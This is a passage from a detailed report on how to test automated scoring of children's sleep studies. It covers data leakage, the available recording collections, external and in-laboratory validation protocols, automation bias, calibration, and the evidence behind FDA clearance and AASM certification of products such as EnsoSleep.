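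CHAT carries the same risk because it includes recordings of children before treatment and again seven months later. Its archive also contained file errors for more than two years. One child's follow-up file was a copy of the first recording, and four other children's first and follow-up files were swapped. A developer who trained a program on first recordings and tested it on follow-ups could have tested it on a recording used to train it. Keeping all of a child's files together in either the training set or the test set protects against both errors.

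The risk is greater for programs that label short windows. If a developer shuffles all the windows before dividing them into training and test sets, nearly every test window will have a close neighbor in the training set, and the two can contain parts of the same apnea.

Leakage can also happen between institutions. Many developers train on the same public collections, such as CHAT, and a test on CHAT is not external for a program that was trained on it. If a developer starts from another team's network, that network's training data count too. Testers therefore need a complete list of the recordings used at every stage. They also have to keep the test results from anyone still choosing settings or cut-offs, because a program tuned to the test set will look better than it is.

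In the CHAT staging study by Phan and colleagues, prior training on the same children raised accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The effect could be larger for a child with an unusual EEG, because few other children in the training set would have a similar one.

### Which recordings are available for testing?

Four large US collections contain the full PSG signals and human scoring.

| Collection | Ages | Size | Patients | Access |
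|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT | 5 to 9 | 1,447 children screened, 464 enrolled | Enrolled children had mild to moderate OSA | Request to NSRR |
| PATS | 3 to 12 | 717 recordings in the Boston team's test | Habitual snoring, large tonsils and an AHI of 3 or less | NSRR |
| Nationwide Children's Hospital | Birth to adulthood | 3,984 recordings from 3,673 patients | Ordinary hospital patients | Request to NSRR or PhysioNet |
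| Boston Children's Hospital | Birth to adulthood | 15,695 recordings from 12,640 patients | Children referred for a sleep study, many with other conditions | Request to the Brain Data Science Platform |

CHAT's main strength is consistent scoring, since one reading center scored the recordings from every site. NSRR's *Childhood Adenotonsillectomy Trial* dates the recordings to 2007 to 2012, so they do not represent newer equipment. BioLINCC, the data repository of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, also has a copy of the trial data. Its page, *A Randomized Controlled Study of Adenotonsillectomy for Children with Obstructive Sleep Apnea*, lists seven participating sleep centers and no restriction on commercial use of that copy.

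Neither CHAT nor PATS includes infants or toddlers, and both trials excluded children with the most severe disease. The highest obstructive index among children enrolled in CHAT was 29.3 at the start of the trial. NSRR also offers recordings from children who did not meet all of CHAT's entry criteria. Testers looking for severe cases should include these recordings, because some of the children may have been excluded for having disease that was too severe.

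PATS is useful for testing programs finished before May 31, 2024, because they are unlikely to have trained on it. NSRR's *PSG_OAI0P* (2024) gives that date for the archive's release of the PATS data.

The two hospital collections cover infants and a much wider range of illness. The Boston collection has 1,833 recordings from the first year of life, but these infants are not typical, even among infants who have sleep studies. Among recordings from infants under 6 months, 62% have a code for difficulty swallowing and 31% have a code for dependence on a ventilator. Sampling rates range from 200 to 512 samples per second, so the equipment also varies somewhat.

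The Nationwide collection would be a natural next test for Pediatric SleepNet because it includes infants and comes from a different hospital. The network would still be untested outside the United States, a limitation that Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge.

Testers should report the number of children as well as recordings, since two nights from one child give less information than one night from each of two children. The Boston team describes its CHAT test as 1,629 recordings from 448 children, or nearly four each. CHAT had only two study visits, so this count can't be right if each child had one recording per visit. Many of the recordings probably came from children the trial screened but did not enroll.

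### A protocol for an external test

Before the test, the team should write down the exact software version, the sensors and every setting, and nobody should change these until the test is over. A change of version can affect the results. With the same central electrode, U-Sleep 1.0 had a median kappa of 0.89 for wake and sleep, while version 2.0 had 0.77. If the developer corrects a fault after seeing the results, the new version needs to be tested on a new set of recordings.

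The team should also decide in advance what result would count as a failure. A hospital might require that the software report no more than 1% of severe cases as normal or mild, and that its limits of agreement for the OAHI be no wider than those between two human scorers. The hospital should apply both requirements separately to infants. A minimum average kappa would not be enough by itself.

The second requirement may still be too loose for some decisions. In the study from Alicante, the limits of agreement between two experts were roughly ±5 events per hour for the total index, wide enough to move a child from mild to severe OSA. Software that matched the experts would be no worse than current practice, but a result near a cut-off would remain uncertain whether software or an expert scored it.

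The recordings should come from every child who had a sleep study at several hospitals between two dates. A hand-picked sample tends to leave out restless children, short nights and loose sensors. The Alicante team, for example, accepted only high-quality recordings of at least 6.5 hours. The Boston team used almost all of its collection but dropped 286 recordings (about 2%), some because of missing labels or badly corrupted signals.

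The results should include recordings that the software can't score. Suppose it fails to score 60 of 1,000 studies and assigns the correct severity grade to 893 of the other 940. The developer could report an accuracy of 95%, but only 89% of the children received a correct grade. A missing grade is safer than a wrong one, so the developer should report the two separately, with the ages and diagnoses of the children in each group. A program that mostly fails in toddlers may be of little use to a children's hospital.

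At least three people from different hospitals should score the recordings without seeing the software's output or one another's work. Each scorer's agreement with the others gives a fair human benchmark. Scoring thousands of nights this way would be very expensive, so the panel could score a random sample from each age and diagnosis group, plus every night on which the software and the original scorer disagree about severity.

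The random sample is essential because a panel that rescores only the disagreements would miss nights on which the software and the original scorer agreed but were both wrong. Its corrections could then raise the software's measured accuracy but not lower it.

The report should give the error in each child's OAHI, time asleep and lowest oxygen reading, and show whether the error changed the severity grade. It should also give separate averages for each hospital, age group and major diagnosis. Infants' ages should be counted from term, as in the scoring rules. If a program has kappas of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.50 at three hospitals, the average of 0.67 describes none of them, and the team needs to find out what went wrong at the third.

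### How many children are enough?

A test can include hundreds of children and still contain few severe cases. Suppose it includes 30, and the software correctly identifies all of them. The true miss rate could still be fairly high. If the software misses a share *p* of severe cases, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* children is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible:

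(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a program misses none of 30 children with severe apnea, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3/30, or about 10%. With 300 children and no misses, the limit is about 1%. A program that misses one severe case in ten would still have a 4% chance of catching all 30. The Alicante study had about 30 severe cases, so even a perfect result there could not have ruled out a miss rate of nearly 10%.

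A single miss raises the limit to about 15% with 30 children and 1.6% with 300. Rates of other kinds of failure are uncertain in the same way. U-Sleep did clearly worse than trained scorers on 3 of the 50 excerpts (6%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%.

If one in ten children referred to a laboratory has severe OSA, a test needs about 3,000 consecutive children to include 300 severe cases. Boston Children's Hospital averaged about 1,100 studies a year, so even a laboratory of that size would need nearly three years. Several hospitals together could reach that number sooner, and their results would also show how much the software's performance varies between sites.

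The same rule applies within each subgroup. Even if U-Sleep had staged all 13 children with Rett syndrome or epileptic encephalopathy acceptably, the true failure rate could have been as high as 21%. A single hospital is unlikely to find 300 children with severe OSA and the same rare condition. A technologist should score these children's whole night by hand until several hospitals have combined enough cases to test the software.

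## How should the software be tested in a working sleep laboratory?

An external test measures how closely software agrees with human scorers. In a working laboratory, a technologist usually corrects the software's draft before a physician reads it, so a child's result also depends on which mistakes the technologist notices. Accuracy figures for the software alone don't measure how well the software and technologist work together.

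In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) measured how a program's suggestions affected the scoring of arousals. The study did not focus on children. Eight professional scorers marked the first few hours of two nights by hand, then revised their marks after seeing the program's suggestions. The researchers combined the unaided scorings into a consensus of 76 arousals. On average, unaided scorers found 53 of these and marked 61 other places. With the suggestions, they found 64 but marked 90 other places, so their average F1 score stayed at 0.57. They readily added events the program suggested but rarely removed their own, and on average they could not tell its correct suggestions from its false ones.

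The same revisions raised the average F1 score from 0.42 to 0.56 when measured against the hospital's own scoring, which had supplied the program's training labels. If a laboratory tests assisted scoring against the software's training labels, an improvement may show only that its staff now score more like the software.

The consensus was also an imperfect reference. It included the participants' own unaided marks, which favors unaided scoring, and the scorers agreed poorly on which places contained an arousal (kappa 0.11).

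A laboratory can test its own staff and software together in four stages.

| Stage | How staff use the software | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | It scores every new recording, but nobody acts on the output | Unusable recordings, diagnoses that would have changed, current waits for reports and treatment |
| Reader study | Technologists score the same nights with and without it | Scoring time, edits, errors caught and missed, changed severity grades |
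| Supervised use | Technologists correct its drafts for real patients and review every night in full | Edits, changed diagnoses, repeat studies, waits for reports and treatment |
| Monitoring | It becomes part of routine work | The same measures over time, blind rescoring, incidents |

### The silent run

A silent run mainly helps find faults in the connection between the software and the laboratory. Choo, Mok and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, describe one that occurred outside their study at a Singapore hospital. An export error gave a recording's voltages in microvolts instead of volts. The program did not detect the error, which the team says an expert would easily have caught.

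The run should include every child, even those with short nights or loose sensors. Staff should count the recordings that the software cannot score and the children whose severity grade would have changed. A second person should rescore those children's nights without seeing either result. During the run, staff should also record how long families wait for a report and for treatment, as a baseline for the later stages.

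A laboratory the size of Boston Children's Hospital's does about 1,100 studies a year, so a three-month run would include about 275 recordings. A fault that affects one recording in 100 would have a 94% chance of appearing at least once. If a tenth of the children had severe OSA, the run would include only about 27 severe cases, too few to rule out rare clinical errors.

Nobody should treat a child because of a silent result, but the laboratory can't ignore a likely missed case. If the technologist reports an index of 3 and the software reports 25, for example, someone outside the child's care team should check the recording within days and tell the physician if the technologist's report was wrong.

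### Comparing readers with and without the software

In a reader study, researchers check scoring done with and without the software against a reference that came from neither the software nor the readers. Half the readers should start with the software and half without it, and each should wait a long time before scoring the same night the other way. Each condition also needs several recordings. Kraft and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the program's suggestions but used only one recording for each, so the differences between the four could have come from the recordings.

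Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman ran a larger comparison with adult recordings. Twelve technologists from one Dutch laboratory scored five nights by hand for each of four tasks. At least four months later, they scored the same nights by correcting the software's draft. For breathing events, the median time fell from 24 to 15 minutes, and the median agreement between scorers (kappa) rose from 0.55 to 0.66. Everyone worked by hand first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

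The drafts also raised the median number of hypopneas per hour from 3.1 to 4.6 and the median number of oxygen drops from 6.5 to 12.0. There was no independent reference to show which figures were more accurate. The scorers agreed better with one another, but an extra 1.5 hypopneas per hour could change a child's result from normal to mild OSA, or from mild to moderate.

Researchers should report how many severity grades changed and whether each edit corrected or introduced an error, because a count of edits alone can be misleading. At the Singapore hospital, where patients were 14 to 75 years old, technologists changed the software's sleep stage in 11.6% of epochs. This raised agreement with the hospital's own manual scoring from 79.6% to 82.2%, but lowered agreement with an outside scorer from 79.6% to 78.4%. Many of the edits seem to have made the staging fit local habits without making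 it more accurate.

Editing the breathing events was more useful. It raised the ICC with the average of the two human scorings from 0.31 to 0.62 for hypopneas and from 0.39 to 0.66 for central apneas. These gains may be overstated, because the technologists who edited the drafts belonged to the group that had supplied one of the two scorings. The ICC for the AHI barely changed (0.958 to 0.962), so a study that measured only the AHI would have missed the benefit.

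Choo and colleagues recommend scanning the sleep staging quickly, with a focus on where sleep and REM sleep begin, and reviewing arousals and types of apnea thoroughly. This may be reasonable for adults, but it would be risky for infants because software gets their sleep stages wrong much more often.

### How much time does assisted scoring save?

Research assistants timed the technologists in Singapore and found that a thorough review of the software's draft took less than half as long as manual scoring. Some of the study's authors work for the manufacturer. Philips (2017), the manufacturer of Somnolyzer, reported that one sleep center using it saved about 20% in scoring costs. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, EnsoData says customers of its scoring program, EnsoSleep, save an average of 62% of the time on PSG.

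| Source | Type of evidence | Manual | Assisted | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman | Adult study, four tasks combined | 135 minutes | 81 minutes | 40% |
| Choo and colleagues | Almost all adults, manufacturer's staff among the authors | 71 minutes | 32 minutes | 55% |
| Philips | Vendor figure, one center | Not given | Not given | About 20% of costs |
| EnsoData, in Sleep Review | Vendor figure | Not given | Not given | 62% |

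None of these figures is specific to children. Children's recordings may need more corrections, which would reduce the saving.

Time savings also mean little without a count of missed errors, because scorers can save time by checking less of the draft. One scorer in Kraft and colleagues' study finished a recording in 5 minutes, compared with a median of 18, by looking only at the places the program had marked. This scorer's arousal count for that recording was the most accurate in the group, but a scorer who worked this way would miss every arousal that the program missed.

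Minimal editing can also produce unreliable results. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman cite a study by Koupparis and colleagues in which the ICC for time awake after first falling asleep was 0.91 with full editing and 0.05 with minimal editing.

### Are reviewers more consistent, or anchored on the same draft?

Automation bias is hard to detect because it makes reviewers agree with one another. *An E-health solution for automatic sleep classification according to Rechtschaffen and Kales* (2005), an early study of Somnolyzer in adults cited by Boira and colleagues, reported a kappa of 0.68 between two experts who scored the same recordings independently. When two experts each reviewed the software's scoring, the kappa between the two reviewed versions was 0.991, and review had changed only about 1% of the epochs.

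The software may simply have made scoring more consistent. If it always scores ambiguous epochs the same way and reviewers accept its scores, arbitrary differences disappear and nothing important is lost.

But the reviewers may also have anchored on the same draft and accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves. An expert working independently disagreed with the software on 20% of epochs, about twenty times the share that reviewers changed. If the reviewers did anchor on the draft, the kappa of 0.991 mostly reflects how little they edited, and a second reviewer would add little protection against the software's mistakes.

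*Computer-assisted sleep classification* (2010), a follow-up study of 72 adult recordings, gives some support to both explanations. The two reviewers changed 4.8% and 3.7% of the epochs, and their final versions agreed on 99%. If they had corrected different epochs, their versions would have differed on about 8.5%, so they must have made nearly the same corrections. They may both have spotted obvious errors, or the software's quality-control procedure may have directed them to the same epochs.

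Review brought the software's sleep staging closer to manual scoring. Boira and colleagues report kappas of 0.71 and 0.72 between the unreviewed software and the manual scorers. After review, the kappas rose to 0.75 and 0.76, so the reviewed staging agreed with the manual scorers about as well as two manual scorers agreed with each other (0.76). Kappa does not measure how many clear errors the reviewers left uncorrected.

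An experiment with planted errors could separate the two explanations. A panel would first score a set of children's nights independently. Researchers would prepare two draft scorings of each night. They would change some of the labels the panel had agreed on to plausible but wrong ones, and they would give the two drafts different defensible labels where the panel had been split. Each technologist would correct one draft of some nights and score other nights without a draft.

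If the software only makes scoring more consistent, technologists will follow their draft where the panel was split, but will correct the planted errors about as often as unaided scorers get those epochs right. If they are anchored to the draft, they will leave many of the planted errors uncorrected. The planted errors should include some that could change treatment, such as central apneas labeled as obstructive or a period of REM sleep scored as wake.

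*World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler experiment of this kind. Sixteen technologists staged one hour of clean recordings from one person, and in some sessions they saw suggestions on half the epochs. A human scorer provided all the suggestions, but the researchers labeled half of them as AI and deliberately made some incorrect.

| Sensors | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
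|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PSG | 85.4% accurate | 90.8% | 82.1% |
| Self-applied forehead sensors | 81.5% accurate | 88.0% | 74.2% |

The technologists resisted most of the wrong suggestions, and labeling the suggestions as human or AI made no significant difference. Wrong suggestions seemed to do more harm with recordings from the forehead sensors, which most of the technologists had never scored before. Technologists who rarely see infants' recordings could be similarly vulnerable.

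Some of the drop in accuracy probably occurred because the epochs with wrong suggestions were harder to score with or without a suggestion. The wrong suggestions included the original scorer's own mistakes, and people tend to make mistakes on ambiguous epochs. Holm and colleagues estimate that correct suggestions could save 17 minutes on a standard night, but they base this on a comparison with wrong suggestions. The average time per epoch was slightly longer with suggestions than without them, at 2.0 seconds versus 1.9.

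### Using confidence to direct review

Some programs flag the labels most likely to be wrong so that reviewers can check them. Somnolyzer bases its green, yellow and red marks on its neural network's probabilities. REST's confidence score is the probability of its chosen answer, and D'Orazio and colleagues suggest that doctors recheck the windows with low scores. *Development of a human-computer collaborative sleep scoring system for polysomnography recordings* (Liang, Shih and colleagues, 2019) proposes that experts rescore only the epochs with low reliability.

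This is safe only if the confidence scores are calibrated, so that labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Good calibration in adults may not carry over to children, because a network can assign high confidence to a pattern that means something different at another age. Boira and colleagues found lower agreement on the amounts of N1 and N2 in younger children, especially those under 6. They did not report whether Somnolyzer marked more of those children's epochs yellow or red.

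Calibration also depends on how common events are. About 22% of the windows in REST's test contained an apnea, compared with perhaps 1.8% on a typical night. If REST is well calibrated on its test set and gives a window a 90% chance of containing an apnea, the odds are 9 to 1, about 32 times the starting odds of 0.28 to 1 in that set. On the typical night the starting odds are 0.018 to 1, and multiplying them by 32 gives about 0.58 to 1, a probability of 37%, so most of these "90%" alarms would be false.

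A laboratory can check calibration during the silent run. Staff group the software's labels by confidence, score a random sample from each group without seeing those labels, and check whether the software's confidence matches how often it agrees with them. Infants need a separate check, as do children with epilepsy, because good calibration in school-age children could hide poor calibration in these groups.

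Even a well-calibrated program makes some errors with high confidence, and a reviewer who checks only the flagged parts will miss them. If software marks 816 of a night's 960 epochs green and 5% of those labels are wrong, about 41 errors remain even after a perfect review of the yellow and red epochs. These errors might do little harm if they are scattered across the night, but they could also be 20 consecutive minutes of REM sleep scored as wake, which could hide enough events to change a child's severity grade.

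The program is especially likely to assign high confidence to errors that have a consistent cause. When a slipped belt makes an obstructive apnea look central, nothing about the event lowers the program's confidence, but a technologist who looks at the whole night may notice that the belt failed.

Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of green epochs in every recording and look over the whole night for failed sensors or an implausible pattern of sleep. They should do this even when the software explains its choices. In Kraft and colleagues' study, scorers generally added more of the program's events when it showed its confidence and the signals behind each suggestion. Showing this information may have made its false suggestions more persuasive too, although the recordings also differed.

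### Supervised use and children who need manual scoring

When the laboratory starts using the software for real patients, a technologist should review each night in full, and a physician should check the signals before making a diagnosis. The laboratory needs to keep both the software's original scoring and the final version. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether an error came from the software or from an edit.

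If technologists make few edits to the software's scoring, the software may be accurate or the technologists may have stopped checking it. To find out which, the laboratory can plant errors in the scoring of old recordings, mix these recordings into the technologists' work, and count how many of the errors they catch. Staff should know in advance that this will happen.

Faster scoring may not lead to faster treatment. Choo and colleagues estimated that the software would save a quarter of a full-time job in a hospital with 750 patients a year, but they did not measure waiting times. If children mostly wait for a bed in the laboratory or a place on the surgical list, scoring time makes little difference. The software could even delay treatment if it rejects recordings that a technologist could have scored and staff ask those children to come back for another night.

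Some children should still have their whole night scored by hand, including infants, toddlers, and children with epilepsy, neuromuscular disease or a complex genetic condition. Ahmed and colleagues found that three commercial scoring programs exclude children under 2, and they recommend developing workflows that keep a person involved. Another reason to read the EEG by hand in children with epilepsy is that Somnolyzer cannot assess the sudden bursts of abnormal brain activity that the condition can cause.

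The laboratory should identify these children from the referral, before the software produces a draft. The software can then serve as a second reader after a technologist has finished scoring. This lets the technologist score without being influenced by the software and still have a chance to catch missed events afterward. Each comparison also adds to the evidence about how well the software works in these groups.

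### Monitoring after introduction

None of these studies followed a laboratory after it adopted the software. Performance could decline if the laboratory buys new sensors or starts seeing younger patients. Technologists may also check less carefully as they come to trust the drafts, and Holm and colleagues call for research on such long-term effects.

Periodic blind rescoring can detect both problems. Every month, the laboratory randomly selects some finished studies and removes all the marks, and a technologist who has not seen the studies rescores them. Scorers normally disagree to some extent, so a second blind scorer should read any night on which the severity grade changes. Rescoring also gives technologists regular practice in manual scoring.

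A small monthly sample can miss rare errors for months. If 2% of final reports contain a serious error, a laboratory that rescores ten studies a month has only an 18% chance of including at least one such report in a given month, but a 91% chance over a year. The laboratory should therefore rescore additional studies from higher-risk groups and report those results separately.

The laboratory should test every software update before switching to it, even if regulators do not require it, because U-Sleep's newer version was worse than the older one at telling wake from sleep in children. It should run both versions on the same old recordings, including those that caused trouble before, and compare each child's index and severity grade. A short silent run with new patients can then reveal problems that the old recordings do not. The laboratory should also be able to return to the earlier version.

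Software updates can also distort follow-up. Suppose a child's OAHI is 6 before surgery and 4 afterward, but the laboratory updated the software between the two studies. Some of the drop may come from the new version. The laboratory can rule this out by running both recordings through the same version, with the same standard of review.

Staff should report errors they catch as well as those that reach a physician, since the same fault may escape notice next time. A useful report includes the software version, the raw recording, the original draft, all edits and any effect on the child's care. The manufacturer needs this information too. An update enabled the program to handle the voltage error that Choo and colleagues describe.

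Before the laboratory starts using the software, it should decide which incidents would make it stop. One example is a severe case reported as normal or mild because the reviewer accepted the software's error. Staff would then score similar children's studies by hand until they found the cause. They would also search the saved drafts for other children with the same error, some of whom may need a corrected diagnosis or another sleep study.

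## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

A laboratory can test only software it can buy, which in the United States usually means software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. For clearance, the FDA does not require a manufacturer to show that its program scores children's sleep studies accurately unless the manufacturer wants to market it for children.

### What 510(k) clearance means

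The FDA regulates scoring software as a medical device, usually in class II (moderate risk). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer picks a product already on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own product is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance. Because the standard is relative, a new program that misses a third of central apneas can pass if its predicate misses about as many.

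Each clearance comes with an indication for use, which states the patients, setting and purpose for which the company may market the product. Physicians may still use the device on other patients at their own judgment. This off-label use is already widespread in pediatrics, according to Policywise's *Beyond the label*, a commentary by three leaders of a US consortium for children's devices. For example, a hospital could run a program cleared only for adults on a four-year-old's recording, but the company could not advertise that use, and the FDA would not have reviewed any evidence for it.

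### Which products cover children?

| Product | Clearance | Patients | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleepImage | August 2019 | Children, adolescents and adults | Estimates an AHI from oxygen and heart or pulse signals |
| EnsoSleep | June 2021 | Age 13 and over in a laboratory; adults only at home | Scores sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and leg movements |
| SleepStageML | March 2024 | Age 18 and over | Scores sleep stages from the EEG alone |
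| Sunrise Air | August 2025 | Age 18 and over | Estimates an AHI from a sensor on the chin |
| Somnum v3.0 | Announced July 2026 | Age 22 and over | Scores full PSG and separates types of apnea |
| Report Studio | August 2026 | No age limit | Displays recordings for manual scoring |

EnsoSleep is the only product in the table that scores a full PSG automatically and covers anyone under 18. Its minimum age is 13, which is also the age from which the AASM allows adult breathing criteria. No automated product cleared since EnsoSleep covers children under 13.

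The adult age limits differ because the FDA counts everyone under 22 as pediatric when it regulates devices (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*). Somnum, whose clearance AASM reported, follows that definition, while SleepStageML and Sunrise Air use the more familiar age of 18.

The FDA (2019) cleared SleepImage after the manufacturer analyzed PSG recordings from 1,334 children, far more than in EnsoSleep's test. According to the public summary, every result exceeded a preset threshold, but the summary includes neither the thresholds nor the results. It also lists no minimum age, so the 2-year minimum for the ring used in Akureyri must come from a later clearance or other labeling. Under the indication, the product is an aid to diagnosis, and users should not act on its output without consulting a qualified professional.

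The FDA (2025) cleared Sunrise Air only for adults, although researchers had tested an earlier Sunrise sensor in 140 children. To extend a product's indication to children, the company has to apply to the FDA with evidence the agency accepts, even if a study in children has already been published.

Report Studio's label has no age limit, which can be misleading. The FDA (2026) cleared the software without clinical data because it does no automated scoring, and the clearance summary makes the clinician responsible for applying the right rules for the patient's age. A laboratory manager who sees "no age restriction" on a product should check whether the software scores anything itself.

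### The evidence behind EnsoSleep's pediatric indication

EnsoData, the manufacturer, described its test in a summary for the FDA, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes in *EnsoSleep*. The company randomly selected 47 pediatric patients from one laboratory's archive, in proportion to how common each grade of apnea was. Nine registered technologists took part, and three of them independently scored each recording. A label became the reference if at least two of the three agreed on it.

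This was a reasonable design. The scorers worked blind, and the sample included patients with neurological, psychiatric and heart conditions. The three scorers failed to reach a majority on the sleep stage in only 2% of epochs, so excluding them made little difference.

The company aimed for EnsoSleep to perform no more than 10 percentage points worse than earlier products. It compared the program mainly with the previous version of EnsoSleep, and with another program, MICHELE, for hypopneas and central apneas. Both sets of comparison figures came from adults. The table shows the share of reference epochs each program labeled correctly, based on the detailed results that Innolitics reproduces.

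| Reference label | EnsoSleep, pediatric | EnsoSleep, adults | Earlier product, adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sleep stages | 89.7% | 86.6% | 78% |
| REM sleep | 80.9% | 90.9% | 79% |
| Arousal | 78.6% | 73.6% | 66% |
| Hypopnea | 68.8% | 66.3% | 60.3% |
| Central apnea | 68.9% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Obstructive apnea | 45.5% | 74.1% | 53% |

The software staged sleep well, and its total sleep time was within about 17 minutes of the reference for most pediatric patients, an error too small to change the AHI much.

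EnsoSleep missed more than half of the epochs that contained an obstructive apnea, yet it met the company's target because the previous version had detected only 53% of such epochs in adults. There were only 105 of these epochs, but the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate, 36 to 55%, is far below the adult result.

EnsoSleep's positive predictive value for obstructive apnea was probably also low, with only about three in ten of its marks correct. It correctly marked about 48 epochs and wrongly marked about 0.3% of the other 38,463, or roughly 115. Many of the wrong marks may have been hypopneas or other types of apnea, since EnsoSleep found 73% of epochs with a breathing event of any kind.

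Under the indication, clinicians should review central apneas by hand and correct them where necessary. The software missed 31% of the epochs that contained a central apnea, so clinicians also need to look for events it did not mark. On these figures, obstructive apneas in adolescents need the same attention, although the indication has no similar warning for them.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

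EnsoData reported that its software's diagnostic agreement in pediatric patients did not differ significantly from the earlier version's agreement in adults, and used this to support its claim of substantial equivalence. The sample was too small for that conclusion.

EnsoSleep identified 78.6% of the pediatric patients with an AHI of 10 or more, with a confidence interval from 45.5 to 100%. Judging from the published percentages, there were probably only about nine such patients. The software might find nearly all severe cases in adolescents or miss half of them. With an interval this wide, even a very large difference from adults might not be statistically significant.

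The earlier version had identified 91% of adults with an AHI of 5 or more. To show that EnsoSleep was no more than 10 percentage points worse in adolescents, the lower end of the confidence interval for the share of cases it identified would have to be above 81%. The lower end was 85.3% at a cut-off of 1 event per hour, but not above 81% at 5, 10 or 15. If EnsoSleep really did identify 91% of adolescents with severe apnea, a test would need about 64 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that it was within the 10-point margin.

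The company calculated that the result at a cut-off of 10 was 12.6 points below the comparison figure, which is outside the margin even before allowing for uncertainty. The summary mentions this exception but still counts all 26 experiments as successful, and the FDA cleared the product.

An AHI of 5 also marks a different severity grade under adult and pediatric cut-offs, so similar percentages at that threshold would not mean that the software was equally safe for both groups.

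### How many AI devices has anyone tested in children?

EnsoSleep has better evidence than most AI devices with a pediatric label. In *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) found that manufacturers had reported testing only 28 of 149 such devices on data that included children and another 22 on adults alone. For the other 99, the FDA documents were unclear about whether the test data included children.

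Three surveys of the FDA's list of AI devices give very different totals, largely because they counted different things.

| Survey | Devices examined | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues | 876, to March 2024 | Labels that explicitly include patients under 18 | 149 (17.0%) |
| Zapotoczny and colleagues | 952, on the list in November 2024 | Labels that give specific ages under 18 | 42 (4.4%) |
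| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | Devices linked to a registered clinical trial | 34 (2.5%) |

The first two results nearly agree, although they look contradictory. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 42 devices with specific ages and 102 with general wording such as "all ages" or "adult and pediatric patients." The total of 144 is close to Brewster and colleagues' 149. EnsoSleep's "13 years and older" is a specific age label, while SleepImage's "children, adolescents and adults" is closer to the general wording. The remaining difference is small enough to come from the dates of the lists and from judgments about ambiguous labels.

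Zapotoczny and colleagues found that about 60% of device labels did not mention age. The FDA's use of "pediatric" can also mislead, because it includes young adults. In *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices*, Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues (2025) examined 101 high-risk devices that the FDA had reported to Congress as pediatric, and half had labels for patients aged 18 and over.

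The third survey, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), covered trials rather than pediatric labels. It found that only three devices had a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Almost all of the 34 trials in the survey excluded children. The team probably missed some studies, because they looked for trial numbers in FDA summaries and many manufacturers leave them out. Tests on archived recordings, like EnsoSleep's, would not normally appear in a trial registry either. But the undercount would have to be very large to change the main finding.

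The Policywise commentators support requiring every label to state whether the manufacturer tested the device in children, but they warn that companies might simply print "not indicated for pediatric use" and do no further work. Pediatric devices already take longer to clear, with a median of 162 days compared with 134 for other devices in Zapotoczny and colleagues' survey. The commentators therefore want the rule to come with financial incentives, simpler validation and acceptance of smaller samples.

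Smaller samples would be a poor choice for sleep scoring, since EnsoSleep's 47 patients were already too few to measure how well it finds severe apnea. Developers of scoring software also need smaller samples less than most developers do, because they can test a program on the existing US collections without putting any child through another procedure. A label that explicitly excludes children would also be more useful to a laboratory than one that does not mention age.

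### The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's certification

The AASM doubts that 510(k) clearance gives sleep centers enough information. According to its *Autoscoring Certification Program*, 510(k) applications tend to rely on companies' internal data, which can include small samples, routine cases and bench tests. EnsoSleep's pediatric sample was small, but its scoring panel was stronger than one would expect from this criticism. The AASM also has a stake in this argument, because it runs the program it presents as the remedy.

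The American Academy of Sleep Medicine is broadly favorable toward AI. In a 2020 position statement, it said that sleep recordings were well suited to analysis by AI. It asked manufacturers to disclose the intended patients and purpose of each program, test it on independent data and help sleep centers evaluate it.

The certification program provides the requested independent testing. It grew out of a pilot that began in 2023 and covered only sleep staging. Since April 2026, companies have been able to submit software for testing on more than 140 adult sleep studies from accredited centers. The test compares the software's scoring with that of a panel of 14 registered technologists. A company can seek certification for sleep stages, arousals, breathing events or leg movements separately, or for all four. AASM requires the software to have 510(k) clearance or an application in progress, and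 to work from raw, unscored full-night recordings.

EnsoSleep v8.3 received full certification in October 2026, valid until October 2029, and is the only product on the academy's list. Three companies, including Philips with its Sleepware G3 software, took part in the earlier pilot, but participation did not amount to certification.

The academy's test improves on clearance because the academy, not the manufacturer, supplies the recordings and the reference scoring. But the academy's public listing gives no pass mark, kappa or error rate for EnsoSleep, so a laboratory can't tell how far it exceeded the standard or which events it missed.

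The program does not cover children. A laboratory that uses EnsoSleep v8.3 for a 14-year-old can cite a certification based on adults and a 2021 test of an older version on 47 pediatric patients, but neither measures how v8.3 performs in adolescents. The certification would not support using the software for a six-year-old, and that use would also fall outside the 2021 indication.

### When the software changes

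A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or greatly alters its intended use. This rule suits hardware better than software that developers may retrain several times a year, so Congress authorized predetermined change control plans in 2022. In such a plan, the manufacturer tells the FDA which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency published final, nonbinding guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

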